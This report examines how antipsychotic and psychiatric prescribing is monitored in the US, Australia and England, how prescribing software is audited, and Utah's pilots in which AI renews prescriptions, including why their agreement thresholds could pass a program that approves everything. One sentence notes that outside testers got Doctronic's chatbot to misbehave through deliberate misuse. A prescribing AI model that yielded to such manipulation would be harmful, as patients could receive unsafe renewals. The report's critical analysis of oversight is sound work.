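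Checking diagnoses against claims should stop nurses from inventing diagnoses on an assessment form. It will do less to stop a medical director who makes a false diagnosis and bills for the visit, and OIG found medical directors who diagnosed schizophrenia to justify the drugs. CMS could look for this by counting new diagnoses in old age and comparing homes owned by the same company, as OIG recommends.

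### Does the measure deter good treatment?

Manatt's *Assessing the Impact of the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure*, a 2025 paper that the Alliance for Aging Research supported, argues that the measure makes homes stop antipsychotics even for residents who need them. Its main complaint is that CMS does not distinguish appropriate from inappropriate use. A resident with bipolar disorder who takes an antipsychotic counts against the home, as does one who takes brexpiprazole for its approved use in Alzheimer's disease. Manatt also suggests that the measure may have led homes to substitute other psychotropic drugs and opioids. Project PAUSE (2024), a coalition that shares many of these concerns, wants CMS to remove the measure from the star ratings.

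This criticism has some force, because people in the withdrawal trials who had recently improved on an antipsychotic often relapsed when they stopped it. A home that stops the drug to protect its rating could therefore cause suffering. The scoring adds to the pressure because CMS sorts homes into ten equal groups, so a tenth of homes will always be in the bottom group, however far antipsychotic use falls. A home that records diagnoses honestly also ranks lower when others falsify theirs. But nobody seems to have counted how many residents go without a drug they need, so it is hard to weigh this harm against the harm from misuse.

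Residents' advocates want CMS to keep the measure and strengthen it. Consumer Voice's *Advocate Letter in Support of Antipsychotic Quality Measure* (2026) credits the measure with reducing inappropriate use and argues that OIG's findings make this the wrong time to weaken it. The Long Term Care Community Coalition (2026), which also signed the letter, publishes the official rates alongside rates that include every diagnosis. Its data have large gaps because CMS, citing privacy, withholds any count between 1 and 10. In a home with 50 long-stay residents, that could hide any rate from 2% to 20%.

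Manatt proposes counting only antipsychotic use that has no indication or documented justification. This would be fairer to careful doctors, but it would depend on records that some homes have falsified. A count of everyone taking antipsychotics is cruder but harder to fake. CMS could publish that count alongside the number of those residents who have a diagnosis that supports the drug, and have clinicians read the files at homes with unusual figures. Homes would then gain less from recording false diagnoses, and a high rate would lead to a review instead of an automatic penalty.

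The measure's future is uncertain. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Trump administration weighs looser policies on nursing home antipsychotic use* relays a March 2026 Washington Post report that the administration was reviewing its policy after lobbying by groups backed by antipsychotic manufacturers. The groups' funding is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, though it does not make their clinical argument wrong. LeadingAge New York's *Ongoing Advocacy on Antipsychotic Quality Measures* noted after the Post's report that CMS had not announced a change.

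### Australia

Australia's Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, a public inquiry that ran from 2018 to 2021, called for immediate action on chemical restraint in its interim report, *Neglect* (2019). Since July 2021, homes have needed informed consent from the resident or a substitute decision-maker before using chemical restraint, except in an emergency. They may use it only as a last resort to prevent harm, after a doctor or nurse practitioner has assessed the resident.

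Unlike the US ban on restraint for convenience, these rules accept that homes will sometimes use drugs to control behaviour, and they set conditions for doing so. This lets staff record the real reason for a drug. But the legal definition excludes drugs that treat a diagnosed mental disorder or physical illness, so a convenient diagnosis can still exempt a prescription from the restraint rules. Ordinary consent law would continue to apply.

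Antipsychotic use in Australia stopped falling in 2021, the year the consent rules took effect, so those rules probably did not cause most of the fall. Publicity from the inquiry and rules from 2019 are more likely causes.

Australia's public indicators are better designed than the US measure in one respect, because homes report each quarter how many residents received an antipsychotic and, separately, how many of those residents had a diagnosis of psychosis. If staff relabelled eight of the 20 residents in the earlier example, the number with a diagnosis would rise by eight, but the share receiving an antipsychotic would stay at 20%. In Australia, that share was about a fifth when reporting began in 2021 and has since fallen somewhat. Homes still supply these figures themselves, so inspectors need to compare them with medication charts.

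### England

The psychiatrist Sube Banerjee reviewed antipsychotic use for the Department of Health in *The use of antipsychotic medication for people with dementia* (2009). He estimated that about 180,000 people with dementia in the UK received an antipsychotic each year and that at most 36,000 of them, or one in five, benefited. He also estimated that the drugs caused about 1,800 extra deaths a year, or 1% of those treated, which is close to the excess in the short placebo-controlled trials.

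Banerjee recommended cutting antipsychotic use by two-thirds within three years. A later NHS audit found that the share of people with dementia who were prescribed one fell from about 17% in 2006 to 7% in 2011. General practices took part voluntarily, and those that did may have been more careful prescribers. The audit covered everyone with a recorded diagnosis of dementia, many of whom lived at home, so its 7% is not comparable with the US figure of 17%.

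England achieved this without publishing what share of each care home's residents take an antipsychotic. The Care Quality Commission considers how homes manage medicines when it inspects them. Because the rates are not published, homes have less reason to falsify diagnoses, but relatives also have less information when choosing a home.

In 2016, NHS England and several professional bodies launched a separate programme called STOMP, which stands for stopping over-medication of people with a learning disability and autistic people. Public Health England had estimated that 30,000 to 35,000 adults with a learning disability were taking an antipsychotic, an antidepressant or both without the conditions these drugs are meant to treat. Under STOMP, prescribers are asked to review these drugs with patients and their families, and care providers can sign a pledge to support the reviews.

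These patients are often much younger than care-home residents with dementia and may take a drug for decades, so an unnecessary prescription can do harm for far longer. Many can also say how a drug makes them feel if they have the right support. A pharmacist who reviews only the chart would miss this, as would software that uses only the record.

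## Audits of prescribers and of prescribing software

Clinical audits are more routine than care home inspections and usually aim to help clinicians improve, while inspections look mainly for violations. The auditor sets a standard, such as discussing the risks with the patient or a carer before starting an antipsychotic. The auditor takes a sample of records, counts how many meet the standard, reports the result to the prescribers and repeats the count later to find out whether the report changed anything. *Standards of lithium monitoring in mental health trusts in the UK* describes a programme in which the repeat comes 12 to 18 months after the first report.

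### How much feedback changes practice

Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a review updated in 2026 with evidence up to June 2020, covers 292 randomised trials, nearly half of them on prescribing. In the median result, feedback raised the share of cases in which clinicians followed the desired practice by 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter showed no improvement. The weighted average was higher, at 6.2 points (confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If doctors now discuss the risks of a drug with 60 families in every 100, feedback would, by these estimates, raise the number to between about 63 and 66.

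Most of the trials combined feedback with something else, usually teaching, so feedback alone may achieve less. Effects tended to be larger when clinicians started from a low level of performance, received figures on their own patients instead of their team's, and got a specific plan for improvement. Comparing clinicians with top performers also seemed to help, but comparing them with the average of all their peers did not. These patterns come mostly from comparing different trials, so they are only suggestive.

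Feedback also has to reach the prescriber. In Ontario, a government agency offers nursing-home doctors quarterly reports on their antipsychotic prescribing. *Effectiveness of confidential reports to physicians on their prescribing of antipsychotic medications* found that of 944 eligible doctors, 210 signed up and only 132 (14% of those eligible) looked at their report. The study also tracked benzodiazepine prescribing, a sensible check on whether doctors were replacing one sedative with another.

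### The Prescribing Observatory for Mental Health

The Prescribing Observatory for Mental Health has audited prescribing in UK mental health services since 2005. According to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *About POMH*, over 60 services have joined, annual membership costs £6,700 plus tax in 2026, and the programme takes no money from drug companies. Staff in each service fill in a form from patients' records. The Observatory then sends back a report that compares the service with the audit's standards and with other, unnamed services.

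Three audits of antipsychotic prescribing for people with dementia each covered between 10,000 and 13,000 patients. NICE's *Prescribing for People with Dementia* (2018) gives the share of cases that met each standard.

| Standard | 2011 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record gives the reason for the drug | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Staff considered possible causes of the behaviour first | 80% | 74% | 72% |
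| Staff weighed and recorded risks and benefits first | 43% | 54% | 55% |
| Staff discussed risks and benefits with the patient or carer first | 49% | 61% | 61% |
| The review covered whether the drug was working | 76% | 76% | 81% |
| The review covered side effects | 47% | 54% | 58% |

Discussions with patients and carers rose by 12 points between the first two audits, far more than the typical effect in the Cochrane review, and then stopped rising. The audits had no control group, and Banerjee's 2009 review had already prompted a national effort to cut antipsychotic use, so the Observatory's feedback may not have caused the whole increase.

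The fall in the second row is worrying because the cause is often untreated pain. The executive summary of the Prescribing Observatory for Mental Health's *Prescribing antipsychotic medication for people with dementia* (2016) gives the 2016 level but doesn't mention the fall.

Nearly every record gave a reason for the drug, but even a poor reason met that standard. In 2016, the reasons in 16% of cases included resisting help with daily activities, which could mean that the patient was frightened or only that the carer was in a hurry.

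It is also unclear how far antipsychotic use itself fell. The share of patients taking an antipsychotic without a separate psychotic illness was 16% in 2011, 13% in 2012 and 15% in 2016. The Observatory's leaders called this "no notable change" in their summary for NICE. But in their full report two months later, they adjusted for differences between the patients in each audit and estimated that the chance of receiving an antipsychotic was 19% lower in 2016 than in 2011. The adjustment is reasonable because each service supplied its own sample of patients, but it can correct only for differences that the forms recorded.

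Audit results can depend heavily on the sample. In East London, the share of patients taking an antipsychotic without a psychotic illness fell from 38% to 4%, but the first figure came from 26 patients and the last from 185. The Observatory warns that its data may not be suitable for ranking services. Avoiding rankings probably also makes services report more honestly, since they have less reason to falsify data than US nursing homes, whose antipsychotic rates count towards a public rating.

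The Observatory's data can also show differences between groups of patients. Paton, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid tranquillisation for psychiatric in-patients with a diagnosis of personality disorder*, analysed 951 episodes in which ward staff medicated a patient with this diagnosis for acutely disturbed behaviour. Staff gave an injection in 64% of women's episodes and 34% of men's, although the level of disturbance was similar. This difference may be fair, because 70% of the women's episodes involved self-harm or an immediate risk of it, compared with 22% of the men's. An audit can find such a gap, but someone has to read the records to explain it.

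Some problems in prescribing practice remain after twenty years of audits. In *Screening for the metabolic side effects of antipsychotic medication*, Barnes, Bhatti and colleagues report six audits of whether services checked for side effects such as weight gain and raised blood sugar. HCPLive's *Not Enough Psychiatric Patients Are Screened for Metabolic Syndrome* describes the result as a significant improvement that still left a significant gap.

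### The Psychotropic Drug Safety Initiative

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs its own hospitals and nursing homes, so it can require them to take part in an audit programme. The Veterans Health Administration's *FAQ* (2017) describes one such programme, the Psychotropic Drug Safety Initiative. In the first phase, which began in December 2013, each facility chose about three of 20 prescribing measures to work on. A facility had to prioritise any measure on which it scored more than two standard deviations worse than the national score. The second phase, from 2015, concentrated on older veterans. The third, from 2017, aimed to get more patients with alcohol or opioid addiction onto effective drugs, so the programme does not always aim for less prescribing.

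Facilities receive scores every quarter, but a daily list of individual patients whose treatment might need to change may be more useful, because doctors can act on a patient's name more easily than on a percentage.

VFW's *Medication Management in VA Healthcare* (2025), testimony from a veterans' organisation, says that benzodiazepine use among VA patients with post-traumatic stress disorder fell from about 31% in 2009 to 11% in 2019, with less success among groups such as older and female veterans. The initiative started nearly five years into that period, so it cannot explain the whole fall.

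*Evaluation of Antipsychotic Reduction Efforts in Patients With Dementia* (Gerlach, Maust and colleagues, 2022) followed 35,742 residents of VA nursing homes. It used barcode records of the drugs staff gave, which are harder to falsify than a home's own summary.

| Drugs | Residents taking them, 2009 | Residents taking them, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Antipsychotics | 33.7% | 27.5% |
| Drugs for anxiety and sleep, including benzodiazepines | 33.5% | 27.1% |
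| Epilepsy drugs | 26.8% | 43.3% |
| Antidepressants | 56.8% | 63.4% |
| Opioids | 32.6% | 41.2% |

Antipsychotic use fell significantly only after the initiative began, which suggests that the initiative helped. However, the share of residents taking at least one psychotropic drug other than an antipsychotic rose from 75% to 81%. Gerlach and colleagues suggest that policies aimed mainly at antipsychotics may push doctors towards drugs that have similar risks and less evidence of benefit.

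The timing complicates that explanation, because use of epilepsy drugs was already rising before the initiative and continued to rise at a similar rate afterwards. Some of the increase, especially in gabapentin, may also reflect treatment of pain. The initiative had targets for antipsychotics and benzodiazepines in dementia, and VA launched a separate opioid safety programme in 2013. Use of all three fell after that year, while use of epilepsy drugs and antidepressants, which had no such targets in dementia, rose. Even so, this pattern, like the similar shift in other US nursing homes, is a reason to track all psychotropic drugs.

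Prescription counts also cannot show whether a doctor considered alternatives. In 2019, Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that VA could not be sure its clinicians were considering all available treatments, because the accreditation body it relied on did not specifically check for this. GAO later reported that VA had responded by reviewing selected patient charts twice a year.

### Auditing the software

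When software helps to choose the drug, an auditor has to examine the software as well as the prescriber. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a five-step method. First, the auditor defines what the software is for and which outcomes are unacceptable. Second, the auditor maps how data reach the software and what staff do with its output, then ranks the possible failures by how severe, frequent and hard to detect they are. The third step is to collect documents such as descriptions of the training data and earlier test results, and the fourth is to test the software. Finally, the auditor recommends whether to keep, fix, restrict or withdraw the software, and plans the next audit.

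To test the software, the auditor reads through known errors to see what they have in common, compares results across groups of patients, and feeds the software difficult or altered cases to see which ones make it fail. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with software that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall but in 50% of cases with abnormal bones or joints. An average can easily hide such a group when the group is small. If 20 of 1,000 patients had abnormal bones or joints, 10 errors among them and 15 among everyone else would produce these rates.

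A program can also be right for the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues describe a model for detecting collapsed lungs that had partly learned to detect chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Its AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who most needed the diagnosis. A model that recommends antipsychotics could similarly learn to rely on an existing antipsychotic order. An auditor could test for this by removing that order from the record and checking whether the recommendation changes.

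These tests don't require access to the software's code. Liu and colleagues argue that auditors can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and reading the answers, and that developers should provide a way to do this.

Prescribing is harder to audit than X-ray readings, because a later scan can confirm a fracture but often nobody can say which drug was right. Auditors can still count clear errors, such as a contraindicated drug, a dangerous dose or an antipsychotic recommended before anyone has checked the patient for pain. They can also measure consistency without knowing the right answer. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, an October 2026 study, does this by testing whether each model repeats its own recommendation and whether different models agree. This does not measure whether the recommendations are correct, a limitation stated in the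 study.

Prescribing software needs testing after release as well as before, because its performance can drift as the software, the patients or the staff's habits change. Rerunning a fixed set of cases detects changes in the software but not in the patients, so a hospital also needs to check a sample of live recommendations. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance below which staff stop using the software immediately.

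Small samples make such a threshold unreliable. Suppose that 1% of recommendations normally contain a serious error, and a hospital checks 100 a month and stops if it finds three or more errors. It would stop needlessly in about 8% of months. If the error rate doubled to 2%, the hospital would still miss the change in about two-thirds of months. Results for smaller groups of patients would be even less reliable, so it makes sense to check disproportionately many records from high-risk groups, such as residents with dementia.

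Some deployed systems are already being checked. Utah's agreement with Legion requires physicians to review the software's renewals. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (2026) describes a study that will analyse how AI transcription tools affect the recording of mental health symptoms. Clinicians there had already used the tools for more than a year. The study is a research project rather than a standing audit, but it is relevant to every audit in this section, because an auditor who reads only the notes will miss a patient's complaint about side effects if the software left it out.

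### What a record of one recommendation must hold

To work out what went wrong with a recommendation, an auditor needs to know more than which drug the doctor prescribed. The table shows what the record should contain, using an invented case based on the 84-year-old man who shouts at night.

| Item | Entry in his record | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age, dementia, other drugs, "shouting at night"; pain score blank | Nobody had entered a pain assessment |
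| Software version | Version number, settings and formulary on that date | Which system to rerun |
| Output | Risperidone first, "check for pain" second, review after six weeks | The software did mention pain |
| What the doctor saw | Only the first option, with the rest behind a button | The screen hid the safer suggestion |
| What the doctor did | Accepted risperidone after eight seconds; deleted the review date | The doctor probably gave it little thought |
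| Reason for the override | "Nights are short-staffed" | The drug may be a chemical restraint |
| What the patient or family was told | After the first dose, a nurse told his daughter it would "help him sleep" | Nobody obtained informed consent |
| Later outcome | Staff wrote "settled"; he fell twice, and a dentist found an abscess in week seven | The notes counted sedation as success |

A conventional audit might pass this prescription because the record includes a reason for the drug, a doctor's signature on the order and a note that the resident became calmer. An auditor with the full record can see that the data, the screen, the doctor and the home each contributed to the failure.

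The auditor can also rerun the case with a high pain score filled in. If "check for pain" moves to the top, the blank field affected the ranking, and the developer could stop the software from recommending an antipsychotic until someone enters a score. If the ranking stays the same, the fault is elsewhere in the software.

Rerunning a language model requires more information, including the hidden instructions the developer added and any documents the model looked up. The auditor should run the case several times, since the answer may vary. If the vendor has retired the version that was used, only the saved output remains, so the record must contain the exact text, not a summary.

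The log should also include recommendations that doctors rejected and cases in which the software made no recommendation. Otherwise nobody can calculate how often the software was wrong or how often doctors overruled it. The developer should record who wrote and who paid for each rule or ranking, since a drug company once paid the health records company Practice Fusion to influence its alerts.

Patients could use parts of this record too. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) proposes a health record that patients carry themselves, with a log they can read. When an algorithm contributes to a decision, the log would explain the basis for that decision in terms the patient can understand. In the invented case, the daughter could have read that the software had no information about pain and told the home that her father had been holding his jaw.

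### Who should audit, and the cost to privacy

Liu and colleagues leave open who should carry out these audits but favour developers and users doing them together. Self-audit has advantages because developers know where their software is weak and clinicians know which entries in their records are unreliable. The Cochrane review also found that feedback tended to work better when it involved a respected colleague the prescriber already knew.

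But a developer that audits its own product can choose the cases, the standard and which results to publish. A hospital that has paid for the software may not want to find that it doesn't work. The Observatory's experience suggests that self-audit can be useful when the results carry no penalty, but a regulator deciding whether software may stay in use has to attach consequences to the results. If vendors can decline an audit, it may cover mainly the careful ones.

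Hospitals could reasonably run frequent audits for their own use, while an independent auditor rechecks a random sample of the same records and tests the software with cases that the developer has not seen. If the hospital finds errors in 1% of the sample and the independent auditor finds them in 4%, the hospital's other figures are probably too low. The independent auditor should publish both error rates.

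Detailed records reduce privacy. A log of psychiatric recommendations may contain a patient's account of suicidal thoughts, abuse or drug use, and patients who know that software stores every word may say less. The log also subjects staff to close monitoring. A doctor who knows that it shows when a decision took only eight seconds might think harder, or might leave the screen open longer without thinking harder.

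The Observatory reduces the risk by collecting pseudonymous data, in which a code replaces the patient's name. Paton and colleagues note that such audits need neither patients' consent nor ethical approval. But this protection meant they could count episodes but not the exact number of patients. Auditors of prescribing software need to follow each patient over time to connect a recommendation in March with a fall in May. A code also protects residents less well in a small care home, where someone's age, drug and date of a fall may identify them.

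A hospital could give auditors coded records and store the key linking codes to names separately, under someone else's control. It could delete most of the conversation text after a few months and keep shorter entries, such as the drug, the software version, any override and the outcome, for much longer. Deleting everything early would protect privacy better, but tardive dyskinesia can take years to appear, and by then nobody could trace the recommendation that led to the prescription.

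## AI that renews prescriptions: the Utah pilots

Utah has authorised two companies, Doctronic and Legion Health, to renew psychiatric prescriptions with software, but only Doctronic had started by 2 December 2026. Doctronic, an online health service, began renewing prescriptions in January, and its permitted drugs include antidepressants. Legion is an online psychiatric clinic, and its agreement covers only psychiatric drugs. Both agreements are part of a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that temporarily relaxes a rule for one supervised product, in this case the rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe.

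In both pilots, physicians check every decision at first, then fewer if the software agrees with them often enough. The agreement rate is easy to collect, but it is a weak test of safety because most renewal requests are straightforward.

### What Legion's software may do

The software may only renew existing prescriptions unchanged. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reports that its formulary (the list of drugs it may renew) includes two anxiety drugs, buspirone and hydroxyzine, and 11 antidepressants, among them sertraline, paroxetine, venlafaxine, bupropion and mirtazapine. *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform* (Pennic, 2026) names only five antidepressants, so Legion may plan to start with a shorter list.

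The agreement excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines, sleeping pills, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate and any drug that needs a new blood test or heart tracing before renewal. These exclusions remove most of the psychiatric drugs that can do serious harm unnoticed, but a questionnaire can still miss some risks of the remaining drugs. For example, venlafaxine can raise blood pressure, and a patient who feels well will not know this unless someone has measured it.

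Patients must be in Utah and stable on their drug. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* adds that a psychiatrist must already be treating them under a plan, and that the pilot excludes anyone hospitalized for psychiatric care within the past year.

Legion must tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI, and patients must opt in. They then prove their identity with a government ID and a selfie and answer screening questions. This process is close to the specific consent that Shaw and colleagues want when software makes a decision. But a patient can agree to use the software without reconsidering whether to keep taking the drug. For example, a woman who started sertraline four years ago after a short talk about side effects could renew it this way without hearing anything about withdrawal.

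The software must pass a case to a Utah-licensed clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy, severe side effects, worsening symptoms, or a mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a clinician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes this handover as immediate, but TechRepublic reports that urgent cases must reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours", which is three working days if a business day has eight hours. Someone who reports suicidal thoughts on a Friday evening needs a crisis line immediately, whether or not the prescription is renewed.

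Human review then decreases in three stages. Clinicians check the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the software's decisions must match theirs more than 98% of the time to move to the next stage. They check the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone out, and the match rate must be above 99%. From then on, they check a random 5% to 10% each month.

Legion must send the state monthly reports on renewals accepted and denied, agreement rates, complaints and adverse outcomes. The state has given up some of its power to enforce licensing rules, but harmed patients can still sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says companies in the sandbox must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves, and may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use.

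### Legion had not launched in April

Several reports in April 2026 mistakenly described the Legion service as already running. ChatAI's *AI-Powered Prescription Refills Roll Out for Mental Health Care* (2026) said it had begun rolling out that month for a $20 monthly fee. An undated Legion Health post may explain the mistake, since it said the company was "now launching the next step" in Utah.

The reports of an earlier launch were wrong. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* on 2 December that Legion still planned to launch by the end of the year. Pennic, writing two days later, describes the pilot in the present tense but gives no start date. Legion's clinic has treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas, but that isn't evidence of how well its software renews prescriptions in Utah.

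The delay may also leave the pilot less time to produce evidence. Legion and the state signed the 12-month agreement in mid-March. If the term runs from signing, as Doctronic's does, Legion had used more than eight months of it before seeing a patient. It will then probably need an extension to complete all three stages.

### Doctronic's broader pilot

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of the earlier pilot. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. A patient verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working, and about any side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. If it finds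 no problem, it can send the patient's pharmacy a renewal for a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply.

The signed formulary of 192 drugs includes 11 antidepressants, as well as buspirone and hydroxyzine, although news reports usually mention its drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. The formulary has no antipsychotics, lithium or benzodiazepines. Utah therefore authorised software to renew antidepressants about five months before it signed the agreement with Legion.

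Nine of Doctronic's 11 antidepressants are also on Legion's list. The other two, nortriptyline and doxepin, belong to an older class that is much more dangerous in overdose, so sending a 90-day supply to someone with depression calls for caution.

| | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 192 at signing, mostly not psychiatric | Psychiatric drugs only |
| What triggers human review | Complex cases, conflicting information, possible complications of the drug | The same kinds of problem, plus suicidal thoughts, mania and pregnancy by name |
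| Pass mark for agreement | No number in the signed agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% |
| Status in early December 2026 | Started in January | Planned to start by the end of the year |

Doctronic's software may well ask about suicidal thoughts, since it must review symptoms of the condition the drug treats. Still, two people taking the same dose of sertraline could have different protection depending on which website they use. Utah could fix this by applying Legion's triggers to every antidepressant Doctronic renews.

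Doctronic's formulary also includes the dementia drugs donepezil and memantine. The agreement assumes that patients will consent, prove their identity and answer the questions themselves, and it makes no provision for a relative or carer who does this for them. A daughter who renews her father's tablets may be helping him, but nobody will have asked him what he wants or checked whether her answers match how he seems.

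### What Doctronic's results show

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incident. Where the software and its supervising clinicians disagreed, the company rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

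Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software's decisions generally matched physicians' in the first five months. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides officials prepared for the medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other, and that it usually erred on the side of caution.

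The latest figures are less favorable. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data that the radio station KUER published in October. Between January and September, the software completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or about a quarter. The rest could include requests that patients abandoned, that the software refused or that a doctor took over. The software is meant to hand hard cases to doctors, but it saves them little time if it hands over most cases.

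Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Legion's software would fail its first stage with that score, because it would have seven or eight disagreements out of 250 and is allowed at most four. Doctronic's system may still be safer than one with a higher score if most of its disagreements are refusals of requests that a doctor would approve.

The absence of adverse events is also weak evidence, because the agreement requires Doctronic to report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware" but does not require it to check with patients afterwards. A patient who feels worse and goes to an emergency department may never tell the company.

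Utah has tightened the terms since the launch. Originally, the whole pilot could move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of drugs must reach 250 separately, and the state must still approve the move. This is a clear improvement, because 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets would show nothing about antidepressants. The state also removed two drugs from the formulary, butalbital (a sedative in some headache tablets) and flecainide (for abnormal heart rhythms).

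The groups may still be too broad. The signed formulary sorts drugs into nine classes, and if these are the groups, most antidepressants fall under "Mental Health and Brain Health". That class also includes melatonin and drugs for migraine, Parkinson's disease and dizziness. If 50 of its 250 prescriptions were for antidepressants and none had a serious error, the true rate of serious errors with antidepressants could still be as high as about 6%. Progress will also be slow. If only renewals completed by the software count, no more than two groups can have reached 250 by the end of September.

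Outside testers got Doctronic's chatbot to misbehave by deliberately misusing it, but the state considers harm to ordinary users unlikely because of the pilot's guardrails.

It is unclear whether Utah extended the pilot when its first year ended in October 2026. The state's FAQ says that an extension requires a decision. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still available in November, which suggests that it continued but does not show on what terms.

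### The medical board's request and the state's refusal

Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot in a letter dated 20 April, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal decision meets the standard of care. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that 11 board members had warned about automatically renewing drugs that can have side effects or interactions. Alan Smith, the board's head, said he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news.

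The state refused, saying that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care". It pointed out in its written reply, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This was a good answer to the fear of immediate harm, but it did not address the board's main objection, which was to renewals that no doctor checks in advance. The state's position was that the software would have to pass tests before reaching that stage, so the dispute depends largely on whether those tests are good enough.

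The state says that the board now has a working group on AI that meets regularly with officials and comments on proposals. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three more pilots in October. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

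The state's strongest argument for the pilots is access to care. It estimates that up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare. A patient who runs out of an antidepressant while waiting for an appointment may relapse or have withdrawal symptoms, and a renewal that takes a few minutes prevents this. Software that asks every patient about side effects, interactions and new illnesses could also be more thorough than current practice. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.

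Physicians quoted in Feedbagel's *Utah Pilot Program Allows AI Chatbot to Prescribe Psychiatric Medications* call Legion's system opaque and risky, and doubt that it will bring care to those who need it. Their doubt about access is persuasive for people without a psychiatrist, because Legion accepts only stable patients who already have one. Others can benefit only if the software frees psychiatrists' time and they use that time to see new patients. It will free little time at first, because clinicians must review the first 1,250 requests. The case for Legion is stronger for patients whose psychiatrist is hard to reach, and Doctronic's broader service may help people whose doctor has retired or moved away.

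Doctors also worry about who is responsible for a mistake. The state's FAQ says a licensed physician's name is on every prescription and that physicians' licensing standards are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the signed Doctronic agreement. In it, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician who acts only as the named prescriber, relies on the software and has no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient could still sue.

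The agreement also exempts the software from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic must log the software's decisions for reviewers, so the information should exist. Utah could require the company to show patients the records of decisions about them.

### What the pass marks can detect

Meeting Legion's pass marks would still leave considerable uncertainty about how often the software and clinicians would disagree in the long run, even though the marks sound demanding. The table shows the worst result that would pass each stage.

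| Stage | Disagreements allowed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests | 4 (1.6%) | 0.4% to about 4% |
| Next 1,000 requests | 9 (0.9%) | 0.4% to 1.7% |

Software with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass the first stage about one time in eight. It would almost certainly fail the second stage, but by then prescriptions would be going to pharmacies before a clinician reviewed them.

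The pass marks also count every disagreement equally. Suppose the software disagrees with clinicians in four of the first 250 cases. In three, it sends a patient to a clinician unnecessarily. In the fourth, it renews the prescription of a man who has just described a plan to kill himself. The software would still score 98.4%, which is enough to advance under the published pass mark.

Utah's rules for a newer kind of pilot, in which software diagnoses and treats conditions such as acne, are better in this respect. To advance, the software must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", the warning signs that should always halt the process. Two independent physicians review each prescription in the first stage, and a severe adverse event returns the system to full human review. In these respects, the safeguards for prescribing an acne cream are stricter than those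 for renewing an antidepressant, which is odd, although starting a treatment is usually riskier than renewing one.

Even a perfect record on emergencies would prove less than it seems. If Legion's software missed none in 1,250 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,250 ≈ 0.54

so the pilot would be slightly more likely than not to miss the problem altogether. At that rate, a national service that handled a million renewals a year would miss about 500 emergencies.

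The monthly checks in the third stage are unlikely to find rare errors either. If Legion renewed 500 prescriptions a month and made one serious error each month, a 5% sample would include one about every 20 months, which is longer than the pilot's first term.

### Why approving everything would usually pass

The most serious weakness comes from how patients are selected. Legion's eligibility rules remove most of the difficult cases before the software makes a decision, so clinicians would probably approve nearly all the remaining requests. If they approved 99.5%, a program that approved every request without reading it would agree with them 99.5% of the time, on average. It would have about a 99% chance of passing the first stage and about a 96% chance of passing both.

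A careful program could do worse. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 requests, of which clinicians would approve 995 and refuse 5.

| Program | Safe requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Agreement | Above 99%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 995 | 5 | 99.5% | Yes |
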